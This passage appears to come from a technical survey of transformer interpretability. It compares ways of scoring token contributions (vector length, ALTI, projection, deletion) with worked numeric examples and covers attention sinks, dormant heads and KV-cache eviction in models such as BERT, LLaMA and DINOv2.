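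GlobEnc then takes the length of each part, which gives one token-to-token matrix per layer. It multiplies these matrices as rollout does, but doesn't average them with the identity matrix first, because the scores already account for the residual connections.

Modarressi and colleagues compared each version of the scores with gradient-times-input scores. Adding the residual connection improved the agreement, but adding the first normalization as well sharply reduced it. With both normalizations, the agreement was better than with neither. They found a likely cause in the learned scaling weights, γ. Each normalization has a few outlier weights, at least three standard deviations from the mean, and these tend to be opposites, so the second normalization tends to shrink the entries that the first enlarges. The researchers present the idea that the two normalizations cancel each other's effects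 as speculation, since they observed the weights but did not alter them.

In a simplified case with only the two scalings, two tokens contribute the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the first scaling multiplies the two entries by 5 and 1, the contributions have lengths 5 and 1, and the first token seems to dominate. If the second scaling then multiplies the entries by 0.2 and 1, both lengths return to 1. A measurement taken between the two scalings would therefore show a difference that is absent from the layer's output.

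The 18.8% for BERT-base was measured at that point in the layer. The large drop caused by the residual connection doesn't depend on either scaling, but the further drop from 22.3% to 18.8% may disappear after the second normalization.

GlobEnc also provides evidence against the equal split. When Modarressi and colleagues kept the raw attention weights but replaced the fixed 50% with GlobEnc's ratios, agreement with the gradient scores improved on all three classification tasks.

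### When normalization comes first

The models that normalize before each sublayer include GPT-2 and the newer encoder ModernBERT, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) sets out in its comparison of designs, and also the Llama and Qwen decoders. In these models, the vector after attention is

x_i + Σ_j Σ_h α_ij^h f^h(LN(x_j))

This is a plain sum, so the mixing ratio can be computed without the split. The split is needed in the next step, when the model normalizes the sum for the feed-forward layer.

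Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, measured how much this later normalization reorders the contributions. They computed the contribution lengths for all pairs of tokens before and after it and subtracted the Spearman correlation between the two sets from 1, so 0 means that the order stayed the same. The average over layers was 0.27 for the corresponding normalization in BERT-base and 0.38 in GPT-2, so moving the normalization doesn't stop it from reordering the contributions. Because they ranked all pairs together, the figures include the effect of dividing different positions by different standard deviations.

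A larger difference is that the residual stream is never normalized between layers, so its length grows with depth as each sublayer adds its output. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) relies on this property in its analysis of Pythia and Qwen models. Each sublayer reads a normalized copy of the stream, so its output doesn't automatically grow with the stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) add in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that a model could compensate by learning larger weights in later layers, but that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, discourages this.

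One study of Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school mathematics problems, divided the length of each layer's attention output vector by the length of the incoming residual stream vector. This ratio is not quite the mixing ratio, because the attention output includes the token's attention to itself. It stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model and fell sharply around the middle, more so for attention than for the feed-forward layers. It rose again only in the last few layers.

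The same update changes the direction of the residual stream vector less when that vector is longer. A perpendicular update of length 1 turns a stream vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but it turns one of length 10 by only about 6 degrees. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) treats this dependence as a design flaw and proposes a network in which a layer's contribution does not depend on the stream vector's length.

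Vector length can also exaggerate how much a token preserves. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a single entry of the residual stream can become very large without much altering what the next block computes, because the block's input is normalized and the stream's direction therefore matters far more than its scale. Suppose the token's own part has one such entry of 100 and the rest of it has a length of 10, while the context adds a vector of length 5. The mixing ratio is about 5%. If the next block scales the large entry down to almost nothing, the relevant lengths are 5 and 10, and the ratio becomes 33%.

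Csordás and colleagues also tested layers by skipping them. When they skipped a layer in the second half of the model for the earlier tokens only, the computations at later positions barely changed, except for some layers at the very top. This matches the small attention outputs there, since positions can only affect each other through attention. But nearly all layers, including the late ones, mattered for predicting the current token, even though their updates are small compared with the residual stream.

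## Turning a vector into a contribution score

The norm-based score and the mixing ratio both turn a contribution vector into a number by taking its length. Other scores compare the vector with the output or measure how the output changes when the vector is removed. When contributions cancel one another, these scores can rank the same tokens differently.

Suppose three tokens contribute (3, 0), (−2.5, 0) and (0, 1). The first two nearly cancel, so the output is (0.5, 1). Four scores give these results:

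| Score | Token 1: (3, 0) | Token 2: (−2.5, 0) | Token 3: (0, 1) | Can be negative? | Adds up to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 46% | 38% | 15% | No | After dividing by the total |
| ALTI | 0% | 0% | 100% | No | After dividing by the total |
| Projection onto the output | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Cosine distance after deletion | 1.08 | 0.29 | 0.55 | No | No |

Length measures how large a vector the token adds, regardless of what the other tokens add. ALTI measures how close the token's vector alone is to the output. Projection measures how much of the output's length the token supplies, and deletion measures how much the output's direction changes when the token is removed.

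### Where the scores agree

The scores usually differ less than this. In the earlier example, where the contributions were (0.07, 0), (0.4, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.3), all four scores rank token 2 first, token 3 second and token 1 last. Token 2 gets 54% by length, 67% by ALTI and 0.64 by projection, and deleting it produces the largest cosine distance, 0.26.

Even in the cancellation example, all four scores rank token 3 first if we treat tokens 1 and 2 as a unit, for instance because they are two pieces of one word. Together they contribute (0.5, 0). Length and ALTI both give the word 33% and token 3 67%. The projections are 0.2 for the word and 0.8 for token 3, and the deletion distances are 0.11 and 0.55. The earlier disagreement was therefore only about how to score two large vectors that nearly cancel.

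Projection is the only one of the four that always gives a word the sum of its pieces' scores (here, 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2). With the others, the result depends on how finely the model's vocabulary splits the text.

### ALTI: closeness to the output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, score a contribution vector by its distance from the output. Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), computes scores within each layer and then combines the layers by rollout. The distance uses the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If y is the output and v_j is token j's contribution vector, the score within a layer is

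max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − v_j‖₁)

Dividing by the sum over all tokens then makes the scores add up to 1.

In the cancellation example, the output has an L1 norm of 1.5. Token 3's vector is 0.5 away from the output, so it scores 1. The vectors for tokens 1 and 2 are 3.5 and 4 away, respectively, which is farther than a vector of zeros would be, so the cut-off sets both scores to zero.

In each entry, a contribution with the same sign as the output counts toward the token's score, up to the size of the output's entry. Any excess counts against the token, as does a contribution with the opposite sign. Token 1 contributes 3 to an entry whose final value is 0.5, so it gains 0.5 and loses 2.5. If no contributions cancel in any entry, there is no excess, and ALTI gives each token its share of the summed L1 norms.

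A token with a score of zero can therefore still affect the output. Without token 1, the first entry of the output would be −2.5 instead of 0.5. The score also can't distinguish token 1, which supports the output, from token 2, which opposes it.

In extreme cases, every token scores zero and the final division is undefined. This happens with the vectors (0, 5) and (1, −5), which add up to (1, 0). It is unlikely in BERT because Ferrando and colleagues apply the score to the whole attention block, including the residual connection and layer normalization. The token's own part of the block's output is usually much larger than the context's part, so it lies fairly close to the output. The output in their formula also includes bias terms that belong to no token, and these can move the output away from all the contribution vectors.

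### The case against Euclidean length

Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for replacing the length used by Kobayashi and colleagues. The first is that length alone would measure what each contribution vector adds only if all of them pointed the same way as the output. The vectors that leave BERT's attention block are anisotropic, meaning they cluster around a common direction, so two chosen at random tend to have a high cosine similarity. The contribution vectors are much more spread out, and in the first layers they point almost evenly in all directions.

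The other reason is that a few entries of a transformer's vectors can be much larger than the rest. Euclidean length squares every entry, which gives the large ones even more weight. In a vector with one entry of 20 and 767 entries of 0.5, the large entry accounts for 68% of the squared Euclidean length but only 5% of the L1 norm.

This second problem also affects projection and cosine distance, because both use dot products. If the output has that same large entry, the entry accounts for about 68% of the sum of the tokens' projection scores, so a token's score can depend mostly on what it adds to that entry. The problem affects ALTI less, although ALTI doesn't distinguish large entries that are distortions from those that later layers rely on.

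Ferrando and colleagues tested the two changes separately by first replacing length with closeness to the output, still measured by Euclidean distance, and then switching to L1 distance. They combined the layers by rollout each time and measured the average comprehensiveness, for which higher is better:

| Model and dataset | Length | Closeness, Euclidean | Closeness, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, short film-review excerpts (SST-2) | 0.134 | 0.300 | 0.317 |
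| BERT, long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.148 | 0.286 | 0.308 |
| BERT, subject-verb agreement | 0.273 | 0.374 | 0.372 |
| RoBERTa, short film-review excerpts (SST-2) | 0.168 | 0.230 | 0.269 |
| RoBERTa, long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.133 | 0.203 | 0.266 |

Closeness did better than length on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency for all three models on all four datasets. Switching to the L1 norm usually helped too, but the gain was small in BERT. The evidence for taking direction into account is therefore stronger than for using the L1 norm. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that L1 matters less in BERT because its vectors are less anisotropic than those of the other models.

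These results come from using the per-layer score together with rollout, so they don't show that the score works well in a single layer. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues tested single layers of BERT, using sentences in which one cue word determines whether a masked word should be singular or plural. For each layer, they measured how much of the score fell on the cue word and how easily a classifier could tell singular from plural using the vector at the masked position. If a score is good, the two measurements should rise and fall together across layers.

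Across the layers, the Spearman correlation was −0.01 for ALTI's per-layer score and 0.12 for length computed over the same parts of the layer. With only 12 layers, neither is clearly different from zero. ALTI did better than length only after rollout combined the per-layer scores, when its correlation with the effect of blanking out each word was 0.17, compared with −0.08 for length.

### Projection: a signed share of the output

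Cunningham and Cirone call their scores contribution weights. They take the dot product of a contribution vector with the output and divide it by the output's squared length:

⟨y, v_j⟩ / ‖y‖²

The score is the signed length of the vector's component along the output y, as a fraction of y's length. For token 1 in the cancellation example, the dot product with y is 1.5 and the squared length of y is 1.25, so the score is 1.5/1.25 = 1.2. Token 1 supplies 120% of the output's length, token 2 takes away 100%, and token 3 supplies 80%. The scores add up to 1 because the contribution vectors add up to y, and the dot product of y with itself is its squared length.

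The score can also be written as a product of three factors:

α_ij × (‖f(x_j)‖ / ‖y_i‖) × cos(y_i, f(x_j))

The first two factors are the attention weight and the length of the transformed value vector relative to that of the output. Their product is the norm-based score divided by the length of the output. The cosine reduces the score of a vector that points partly away from the output and makes the score negative if the vector points against the output.

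Cunningham and Cirone found that these factors vary largely independently in LLaMA-3.1-8B. On a logarithmic scale, the size of the cosine had a correlation of 0.147 with attention weight and −0.070 with relative length. For all tokens except the first, attention weight alone explained 45% of the variation in the scores, attention weight times relative length explained 58%, and attention weight times cosine explained 83%.

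They conclude that direction matters more than length. But when they included the first token, attention weight times relative length explained 49% of the variation, compared with 31% for attention weight times cosine. Their conclusion therefore holds for ordinary tokens but not for the scores as a whole. The analysis describes what makes a projection score large, but not whether a large score identifies an important token.

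When a layer has several heads, a token's vector can be projected onto either the head's output or the layer's output. Projecting onto the head's output shows how much of that output the token supplies. The layer projection also depends on whether the head's output points the same way as those of the other heads. Suppose one head outputs (2, 0) and another outputs (−1, 0), so the layer's output is (1, 0). A token that supplies everything in the second head scores 1 within that head but −1 within the layer. The layer scores add up to 1 over all tokens and heads together.

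Projection scores are also hard to interpret when contributions cancel. If two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (−2.9, 0), the output is (0.1, 0) and their scores are 30 and −29. The scores still add up to 1, but they can't be read as ordinary shares because neither lies between 0 and 1. If the output is exactly zero, the scores are undefined.

A token can also have a projection score of zero and still affect the output strongly. If two tokens contribute the vectors (0, 5) and (1, −5), the output is their sum, (1, 0). The first vector scores 0 because it is perpendicular to the output, but deleting it leaves (1, −5), which points about 79 degrees away from the original output. The first vector's only effect is to cancel the −5 in the second, which the projection score doesn't measure.

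Even without cancellation, projection gives more weight to long vectors than length does. The projection scores of perpendicular vectors are proportional to their squared lengths, so two perpendicular vectors with lengths 3 and 1 have projection scores of 90% and 10%, compared with length scores of 75% and 25%.

### When a large share is of little use

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, had already used the same formula to compare the parts of BERT rather than tokens. They wanted a measure that depends on both direction and relative size. They split each of BERT's vectors into four terms, one each from the input, the attention layers, the feed-forward layers and the biases, and applied the formula to 10,000 sentences sampled from European Parliament proceedings. The attention term's average share did not exceed 0.3 in any layer, while the feed-forward term's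 was 0.4 or more in most layers.

They then tried to recover the original word pieces from each term separately. With BERT's own output matrix, the feed-forward term gave the right answer in only 1.36% of cases, and the attention term in 39.64%. Adding the biases to the feed-forward term raised its accuracy to 48.78%. A newly trained classifier reached about 54% with the feed-forward term, compared with 49% with the attention term, so the feed-forward term did contain useful information.

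The ranking also depended on the task. The attention term did better than the feed-forward term at identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses (66.7% versus 64.6%), despite having a smaller share. Projection, like length, doesn't measure how much later computation uses a term's direction.

In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) object more generally to reducing contribution vectors to single numbers in every layer, as rollout requires. For example, the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) have the same length, but a later matrix might use only the first entry. Replacing both vectors with the number 3 loses this difference. DecompX therefore carries the vectors through all the layers and converts them into scores only at the end, where the model's classifier gives one number per token for each possible answer.

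### Deletion: how the output changes without the token

The deletion score removes a token's contribution vector from the sum and measures the cosine distance between the new output and the old one. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine, so it is 0 when the direction stays the same, 1 when the outputs are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. Deleting token 1 from the cancellation example leaves (−2.5, 1), which is slightly more than 90° from the original (0.5, 1), so the distance is 1.08. Deleting token 2 leaves (3, 1), which changes the direction less than deleting token 3 does, although token 2's vector is 2.5 times as long.

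The result depends on the choice of distance. With Euclidean distance instead, the score is the length of the contribution vector, because removing v_j from a sum moves the sum by exactly ‖v_j‖. Length is therefore also a deletion score, but it measures how far the output moves rather than how much its direction changes.

Cosine distance ignores changes in length. If two tokens contribute (9, 0) and (1, 0), deleting either one leaves the direction of their sum unchanged, so both score zero, while length, ALTI and projection all give them 90% and 10%. Ignoring length is reasonable if later computation depends only on direction, but otherwise the score misses the large change from deleting the first token.

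Value zeroing also uses cosine distance, but it compares the outputs of the whole layer, after the residual connections, the normalizations and the feed-forward network. Mohebbi and colleagues state that any suitable distance would work, and that they chose cosine because earlier studies had found it works better than other measures for text models.

ALTI compares the output with the token's vector alone, which is roughly the opposite of deletion. The difference resembles that between sufficiency, which keeps only the selected tokens, and comprehensiveness, which removes them. In the cancellation example, removing token 1 changes the output a lot, but its vector alone is a poor substitute for the output, so deletion ranks it first and ALTI gives it a score of zero.

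### Silencing value vectors in four language models

In their silencing experiment on four decoders of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Cunningham and Cirone compared four scores, each of which adds one factor to the one before it:

- the attention weight;
- the attention weight times the length of the transformed value vector;
- that product divided by the length of the layer's output;
- the absolute value of the projection score, which also includes the cosine.

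The texts were at most 512 tokens long and came from GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages). In each head, the researchers averaged a token's scores over its own position and all later ones. They then set the transformed value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, layer by layer, so that each change affected the layers after it.

If a score works well, perplexity should rise sharply when the highest-ranked tokens are silenced and very little when the lowest-ranked ones are. On GSM8K, projection did best in both tests, in all four models and at every removal rate. Raw attention did worst. The paper plots these results without listing the values, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

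Adding the cosine improved results the most, while dividing by the length of the layer's output helped only slightly. Cunningham and Cirone suggest that the division helps because it reflects each head's influence on the layer. But it divides all heads at a given position by the same number, so it can only change how much each position counts in the average, not how the heads compare at that position.

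The methods ranked in the same order on FineWeb-Edu, except that raw attention initially behaved differently in DeepSeek-7B when the researchers silenced the highest-ranked tokens. The order was less stable when they ranked tokens across all layers instead of within each layer. Projection still did better in most conditions, but by a smaller margin, and the results for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B became erratic.

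Another experiment silenced the lowest-ranked tokens in LLaMA-3.1-8B while it answered benchmark questions, including exam questions from MMLU and yes/no questions from BoolQ. Projection allowed more tokens to be silenced before accuracy fell below its normal level.

### What the silencing test favours

The test zeroes the same transformed value vectors that three of the four scores measure, which gives those scores an advantage over raw attention weights. That advantage doesn't guarantee a better result, because perplexity also depends on what the later layers do with the changed output. Still, the experiment is better evidence about which value vectors matter to the model's predictions than about which words do. The words stay in the text and their vectors stay in the residual stream, although Cunningham and Cirone's plain-language summary describes the test as removing words.

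The test uses absolute values, so it doesn't check whether the sign of a projection score is informative. A token that strongly opposes the output ranks as high as one that strongly supports it. In the cancellation example, the absolute scores are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, which rank the tokens in the same order as the lengths do.

A ranking of individual tokens also can't show how removing several at once will change the output. Tokens 1 and 2 rank highest by both length and absolute projection, but removing them together changes the output less than removing any other pair. The cosine distance is 0.11, compared with 0.55 for tokens 2 and 3 and 1.45 for tokens 1 and 3.

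The comparison also omits ALTI, the other score that uses direction. In an appendix, Cunningham and Cirone object that a distance can't distinguish support from opposition and doesn't split the output into parts that add up to a meaningful total. Both objections are sound, although the formula they criticize leaves out the attention weight, which ALTI includes in the contribution vector. The experiment therefore shows that direction adds useful information to length, but not that projection is the best way to use direction.

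In their main experiment, Cunningham and Cirone protect attention sinks from removal. They treat a token as a sink if its cosine similarity with the special token at the start of the text is above 0.95, and they argue that such tokens carry no meaning. When they allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, while choosing tokens by projection led to a much more gradual decline.

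They interpret the collapse as a failure of attention weights, which rank sinks first. But by the usual standard of comprehensiveness, a sharp decline after removing the highest-ranked tokens counts as a success. Which score does better depends on whether importance means carrying the content of the text or being necessary to the model's predictions. The same paper finds that shrinking a sink's value vector makes predictions worse. The opposite test, in which the researchers silenced the lowest-ranked tokens, shows the drawback of ranking sinks low. Qwen3-8B has several sinks that most of the scores rank as unimportant, and its predictions deteriorated early in this test.

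## Tokens that receive much attention and contribute little

Attention weight and contribution differ most at a few tokens that carry little or no meaning, such as BERT's separator [SEP]. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages for *What Does BERT Look At?* and found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP]. Most passages had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so evenly spread attention would have given [SEP] about 1/64 of the attention. Heads in early layers often attended to [CLS] instead, and those in late layers attended to periods and commas.

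### The no-operation hypothesis

Clark and colleagues suggest that attention to [SEP] works as a "no-op", a computer instruction that does nothing, which a head uses when its function doesn't apply to the current word. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and for words other than nouns it attends mostly to [SEP]. Another possible explanation is that [SEP] gathers a summary of the passage for other tokens to use. In that case, its own attention should spread over the whole passage, but they found that more than 90% of it stayed on the two separators.

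To test this idea, they computed the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for attention to [SEP] were very small. They concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] hardly changes BERT's outputs.

Short value vectors could explain the small gradients, because the derivative of a head's output with respect to α_ij is f(x_j). Kobayashi and colleagues compared attention weight with the length of f(x) for each type of token:

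| Token type | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
| Other tokens | −0.06 |

Within one head and one text, a token has the same transformed value vector for every position that attends to it. The correlation of −0.69 must therefore come mainly from differences between heads and between texts. The vector for [SEP] tends to be shorter where [SEP] receives more attention, and the two factors largely cancel. Kobayashi and colleagues take the small contributions as support for the no-operation hypothesis.

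### Attention sinks in decoders

Decoders show a similar pattern at the start of the text. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "attention sinks" for tokens that receive much attention regardless of their relevance. In Llama-2-7B, heads above the first two layers attended heavily to the first token. Xiao and colleagues trace this to the softmax, which makes a head place its attention somewhere even when its query matches none of the earlier tokens. That attention tends to go to the first token because every later position can attend to it.

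Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads in which the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average. On natural texts of 64 tokens, they found this in 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B and 77% of those in GPT2-XL. The figure for LLaMA3-8B was still 91% on random tokens. It fell to zero when one token was repeated throughout the text, because all positions then have identical vectors and the attention spreads over them.

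In LLaMA3-8B, the first token has a much longer residual stream vector than the other tokens, but a much shorter key and value. A few very large entries account for most of the residual vector's length. The normalization before attention keeps those entries large and shrinks the others, so a head can give the first token a short value if its value matrix shrinks those few directions. Although the key is short, it points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, so its dot product with them is still high.

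### Heads that switch off

A sink is useful to a head whose output is needed only on some inputs. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call a head dormant when it attends to a sink and adds little, and active when it attends to other tokens and adds a lot. They found a head in Llama 2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on computer code. Zeroing its output made predictions much worse on code but had little effect on Wikipedia text.

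To study how such heads develop, Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of 64 different characters. For most characters, the probabilities of the next character depended only on the current one. After three trigger characters (t, e and the space), the model had to repeat the character before the trigger. The feed-forward layer learned the next-character probabilities, and the attention head learned to copy. When there was nothing to copy, the head attended to a start token with a very short value vector.

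They attribute this to high attention and short value vectors reinforcing each other during training. When the head isn't needed, adding an ordinary value vector makes the prediction worse, so training moves attention to the token with the shortest vector. The more attention that token receives, the more its own vector affects the output, so training shortens it further. Both trends continued long after the model had nearly solved the task.

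Training checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model, show the same combination. In layer 24, the sinks' share of attention rose quickly to between 90% and 100%, and their value vectors became much shorter than those of other tokens. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish that each trend causes the other.

If sinks exist because the weights must sum to 1, relaxing that constraint should remove them. Guo and colleagues removed the sink from their small model by replacing the softmax with a function whose outputs can all be zero. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in language models of up to 1 billion parameters that used sigmoid attention, which computes each weight independently.

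*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the softmax but multiplies the attention output by a gate, a set of numbers computed from the attending token. These numbers are often close to zero. Models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sinks. The gate can shrink a head's output directly, so the head no longer has to attend to a token with a short value vector to keep its output small.

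According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still receive a substantial share of attention even though the model has a built-in sink, a learned parameter meant to absorb surplus attention. The paper suggests identifying the remaining sinks by their high attention weights and short value vectors. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) also uses more than attention to the first token. Its criteria for an inactive head include the length of the first token's value vector and the length of the head's output at the last position.

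### Sinks with long value vectors

Some sinks contribute a lot. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, studied image models, whose tokens are mostly small patches of a picture. They distinguish no-operation sinks, which have short value vectors, from broadcast sinks, which have value vectors of ordinary length and add nearly the same vector at every position.

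They also prove that a sink which takes almost all the attention must have a short vector if the head's output is to be small. Suppose the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, no value vector is longer than V, and the output is no longer than δ. Then the sink's vector can't be longer than

(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If the sink receives 95% of the attention and the other tokens' value vectors have length at most V = 2, those tokens together add a vector of length at most 0.1. This is too short to cancel a long vector from the sink, so for the output to be no longer than 0.05, the sink's value vector can have length at most about 0.16.

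DINOv2-G, a large image model, has both kinds of sink. In its early and middle layers, many sinks have vectors less than a fifth of the typical length. In deeper layers, other sinks have vectors of ordinary length. Both kinds look the same in an attention map, but the norm-based score distinguishes them.

In an image model that Fesser and colleagues trained, gating reduced the number of no-operation sinks per image from 0.25 to zero but raised the number of broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Removing the need for a no-operation therefore doesn't guarantee a model without sinks.

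*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. It uses attention to sinks to detect hallucinations, and finds that this signal seems to come mainly from sinks with longer value vectors, though not in every layer.

### Why a short vector still matters

A token can add almost nothing to a head's output and still change it greatly. Let token s have attention weight α_s, and let r_i be the average of the other tokens' transformed value vectors, weighted by their attention weights after rescaling them to sum to 1. The output at position i is then

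y_i = α_s f(x_s) + (1 − α_s) r_i

If f(x_s) is close to zero, the output is approximately (1 − α_s) r_i. The sink scales down everything that the other tokens contribute.

In the three-token example, token 1 has a weight of 0.7, so the factor is 0.3. The average of tokens 2 and 3 is about (1, 1.67), with a length of 1.94. Multiplying it by 0.3 and adding token 1's contribution of (0.07, 0) gives the output (0.37, 0.5), with a length of 0.62. Token 1's norm-based score is only 0.07, although its attention weight makes the output about a third as long as it would otherwise be.

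When a sink takes nearly all of the attention, a small change in its weight greatly changes how much the other tokens contribute. Lowering the sink's weight from 0.99 to 0.98 doubles the contribution of every other token. Layer normalization doesn't undo this scaling, because the model first adds the head's output to the outputs of the other heads and to the residual stream.

This also limits what the gradients in BERT can tell us. Clark and colleagues took the gradient with respect to one attention weight, which treats the other weights as fixed. In the model, raising a token's score before the softmax lowers the weights of all the others. The derivative of the output with respect to that score is

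α_s (f(x_s) − y_i)

For token 1 in the example, this is about (−0.19, −0.35), while the derivative with respect to its weight alone is (0.1, 0). Small gradients for [SEP] therefore indicate that its value vector has little effect, but not that BERT could move the attention elsewhere without consequences. The no-operation hypothesis implies that moving it would have consequences, since a head adds little only while its attention stays on the sink.

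Fesser and colleagues' results on image models are consistent with this. Zeroing the value vectors of no-operation sinks changed the model's final vectors very little, but removing the attention to those sinks changed the final vectors much more.

### Do sinks oppose the other tokens?

The no-operation sink described so far is passive, because it holds surplus attention and its value vector is too short to contribute much. Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks in language models are active, because their value vectors point against those of other tokens and cancel part of what those tokens add.

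The direction of the vectors is the most direct evidence. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's transformed value vector has an average cosine of about −0.2 with a later token's, while the vectors of two later tokens have a cosine of about 0.2. The later tokens' vectors therefore share a direction, and their contributions add up along it even when each token receives little attention. Cunningham and Cirone propose that the sink subtracts this unwanted sum.

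Opposing the other tokens is different from opposing the output. The first token receives 71% of the attention in LLaMA-3.1-8B, and its projection score (the signed share of the layer's output that it supplies) averages 14%. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the figures are 63% and 24%. These scores are positive, so on balance the first token points the same way as the output. That is what we would expect if many heads attend almost entirely to the sink, since their outputs then consist largely of its vector. (The paper prints the same figures for the 3-billion-parameter model as for the 8-billion-parameter one, so one row may be a copying error.)

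Cunningham and Cirone also plot the length of a head's output against the sink's attention weight. If the sink's vector were zero, the output would be shortest at a weight of 1. They find the minimum at a lower weight and attribute this to the sink's opposition. Their approximation for the length is

‖y_i‖ ≈ √(α²‖f(x_s)‖² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²)

where α is the sink's weight, κ is the length of the average of the other vectors, and γ is that average's dot product with the sink's vector. A negative γ means that the sink opposes the average.

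But the output can be shortest at a weight below 1 even when the sink's vector doesn't oppose the average. Suppose the average has a length of 1 and the sink's vector has a length of 0.1. If the two are perpendicular, the output is shortest at a weight of 0.99. If their cosine is −0.5, the minimum moves to about 0.95. A minimum below 1 shows only that the sink's vector isn't zero and doesn't point too closely in the direction of the average.

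The same numbers indicate how much opposition adds to the scaling:

| Sink's attention weight | Output length with a zero vector | Output length with an opposing vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

At a weight of 0.7, the scaling shortens the output from 1 to 0.30, and the opposing vector shortens it only a little further. At 0.95, the opposing vector makes the output longer than a zero vector would. It more than cancels the other tokens' remaining contribution along its own direction, and it also adds a component at right angles to that contribution. A longer sink vector would have a larger effect, but for vectors this short, suppression comes mainly from the attention weight.

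In a more direct test, Cunningham and Cirone gradually shortened the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of the same model, and perplexity rose steadily over 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each. This is good evidence against the view that the vector is too short to matter. It is weaker evidence that opposition is the reason, since shortening a vector reduces everything it contributes, whatever its direction. A sink adds a multiple of the same vector at every later position in a text, much as a bias would, and later layers may rely on it. Changing the vector's direction while keeping its length would help distinguish these explanations.

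Results from image models make the bias explanation plausible. When Fesser and colleagues replaced a broadcast sink's value vector with the head's average sink vector, or with a sink vector from another image, the model's final vectors changed much less than when they used an ordinary token's vector. For no-operation sinks, even a zero vector made little difference. Cunningham and Cirone didn't separate the two kinds of sink, so the rise in perplexity they found could come partly from heads in which the first token works as a broadcast sink.

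They also report that without the sink's vector, short head outputs fall within the range of directions that 90% of the other value vectors occupy. They interpret this as the drift that the sink normally prevents. However, once the sink's vector is zero, the output is a positively weighted sum of the other vectors, so it would tend to lie in that range anyway.

The small model of Guo and colleagues suggests how a sink token could be both passive and active. In their analysis, training can settle on a sink vector that exactly cancels what the other tokens add, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the prediction. If the sink has a weight of 0.9, its vector must point opposite to the average of the others and be one ninth as long. The more attention the sink receives, the shorter its vector can be. The analysis assumes the same mix of other tokens at every position, but the mix varies in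 real text, so a fixed vector could cancel only the part that recurs.

An experiment by Xiao and colleagues also suggests that giving a model somewhere to put surplus attention may not be enough. They trained a 160-million-parameter model with an extra 1 in the softmax's denominator, which is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are both zero. The model still depended on real tokens at the start of the text. Its perplexity was 18.01 with four of them available, 19.90 with one and 29,214 with none. But a zero key gives the added token the same score for every query, so the model may have needed a more flexible key rather than an opposing value.

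### Choosing which tokens to keep in memory

A decoder caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with the text, and many methods save memory by discarding tokens that seem unimportant. Zhiyu Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in a paper subtitled *Value Also Matters*, argue against ranking tokens by attention alone. Cunningham and Cirone list the paper among methods that use the geometry of the stored vectors to compress the cache.

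Attention sinks are a difficult case for a rule that discards tokens based on the length of their value vectors. Discarding a token removes its key as well as its value, so the attention it received goes to the remaining tokens. In the three-token example, the norm-based score would discard token 1 first, although removing it changes the output most.

Xiao and colleagues measured how much harm this can do in Llama-2-13B, using a book of 65,000 tokens and a cache with room for 1,024:

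| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Replacing the first tokens with line breaks works almost as well as keeping them, so the model depends on having sinks at the start rather than on what those tokens mean. Removing the first tokens harms some models more than others. In a similar test with a larger cache, removing them raised Falcon-7B's perplexity only from 12.12 to 17.90.

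A cache that ranks tokens by the length of their value vectors therefore needs a separate rule to protect the sinks. It could also keep a sink's key and discard only its value, which would leave the attention weights in that layer unchanged. The rise in perplexity that Cunningham and Cirone observed suggests that even this would worsen LLaMA-3.1-8B's predictions.

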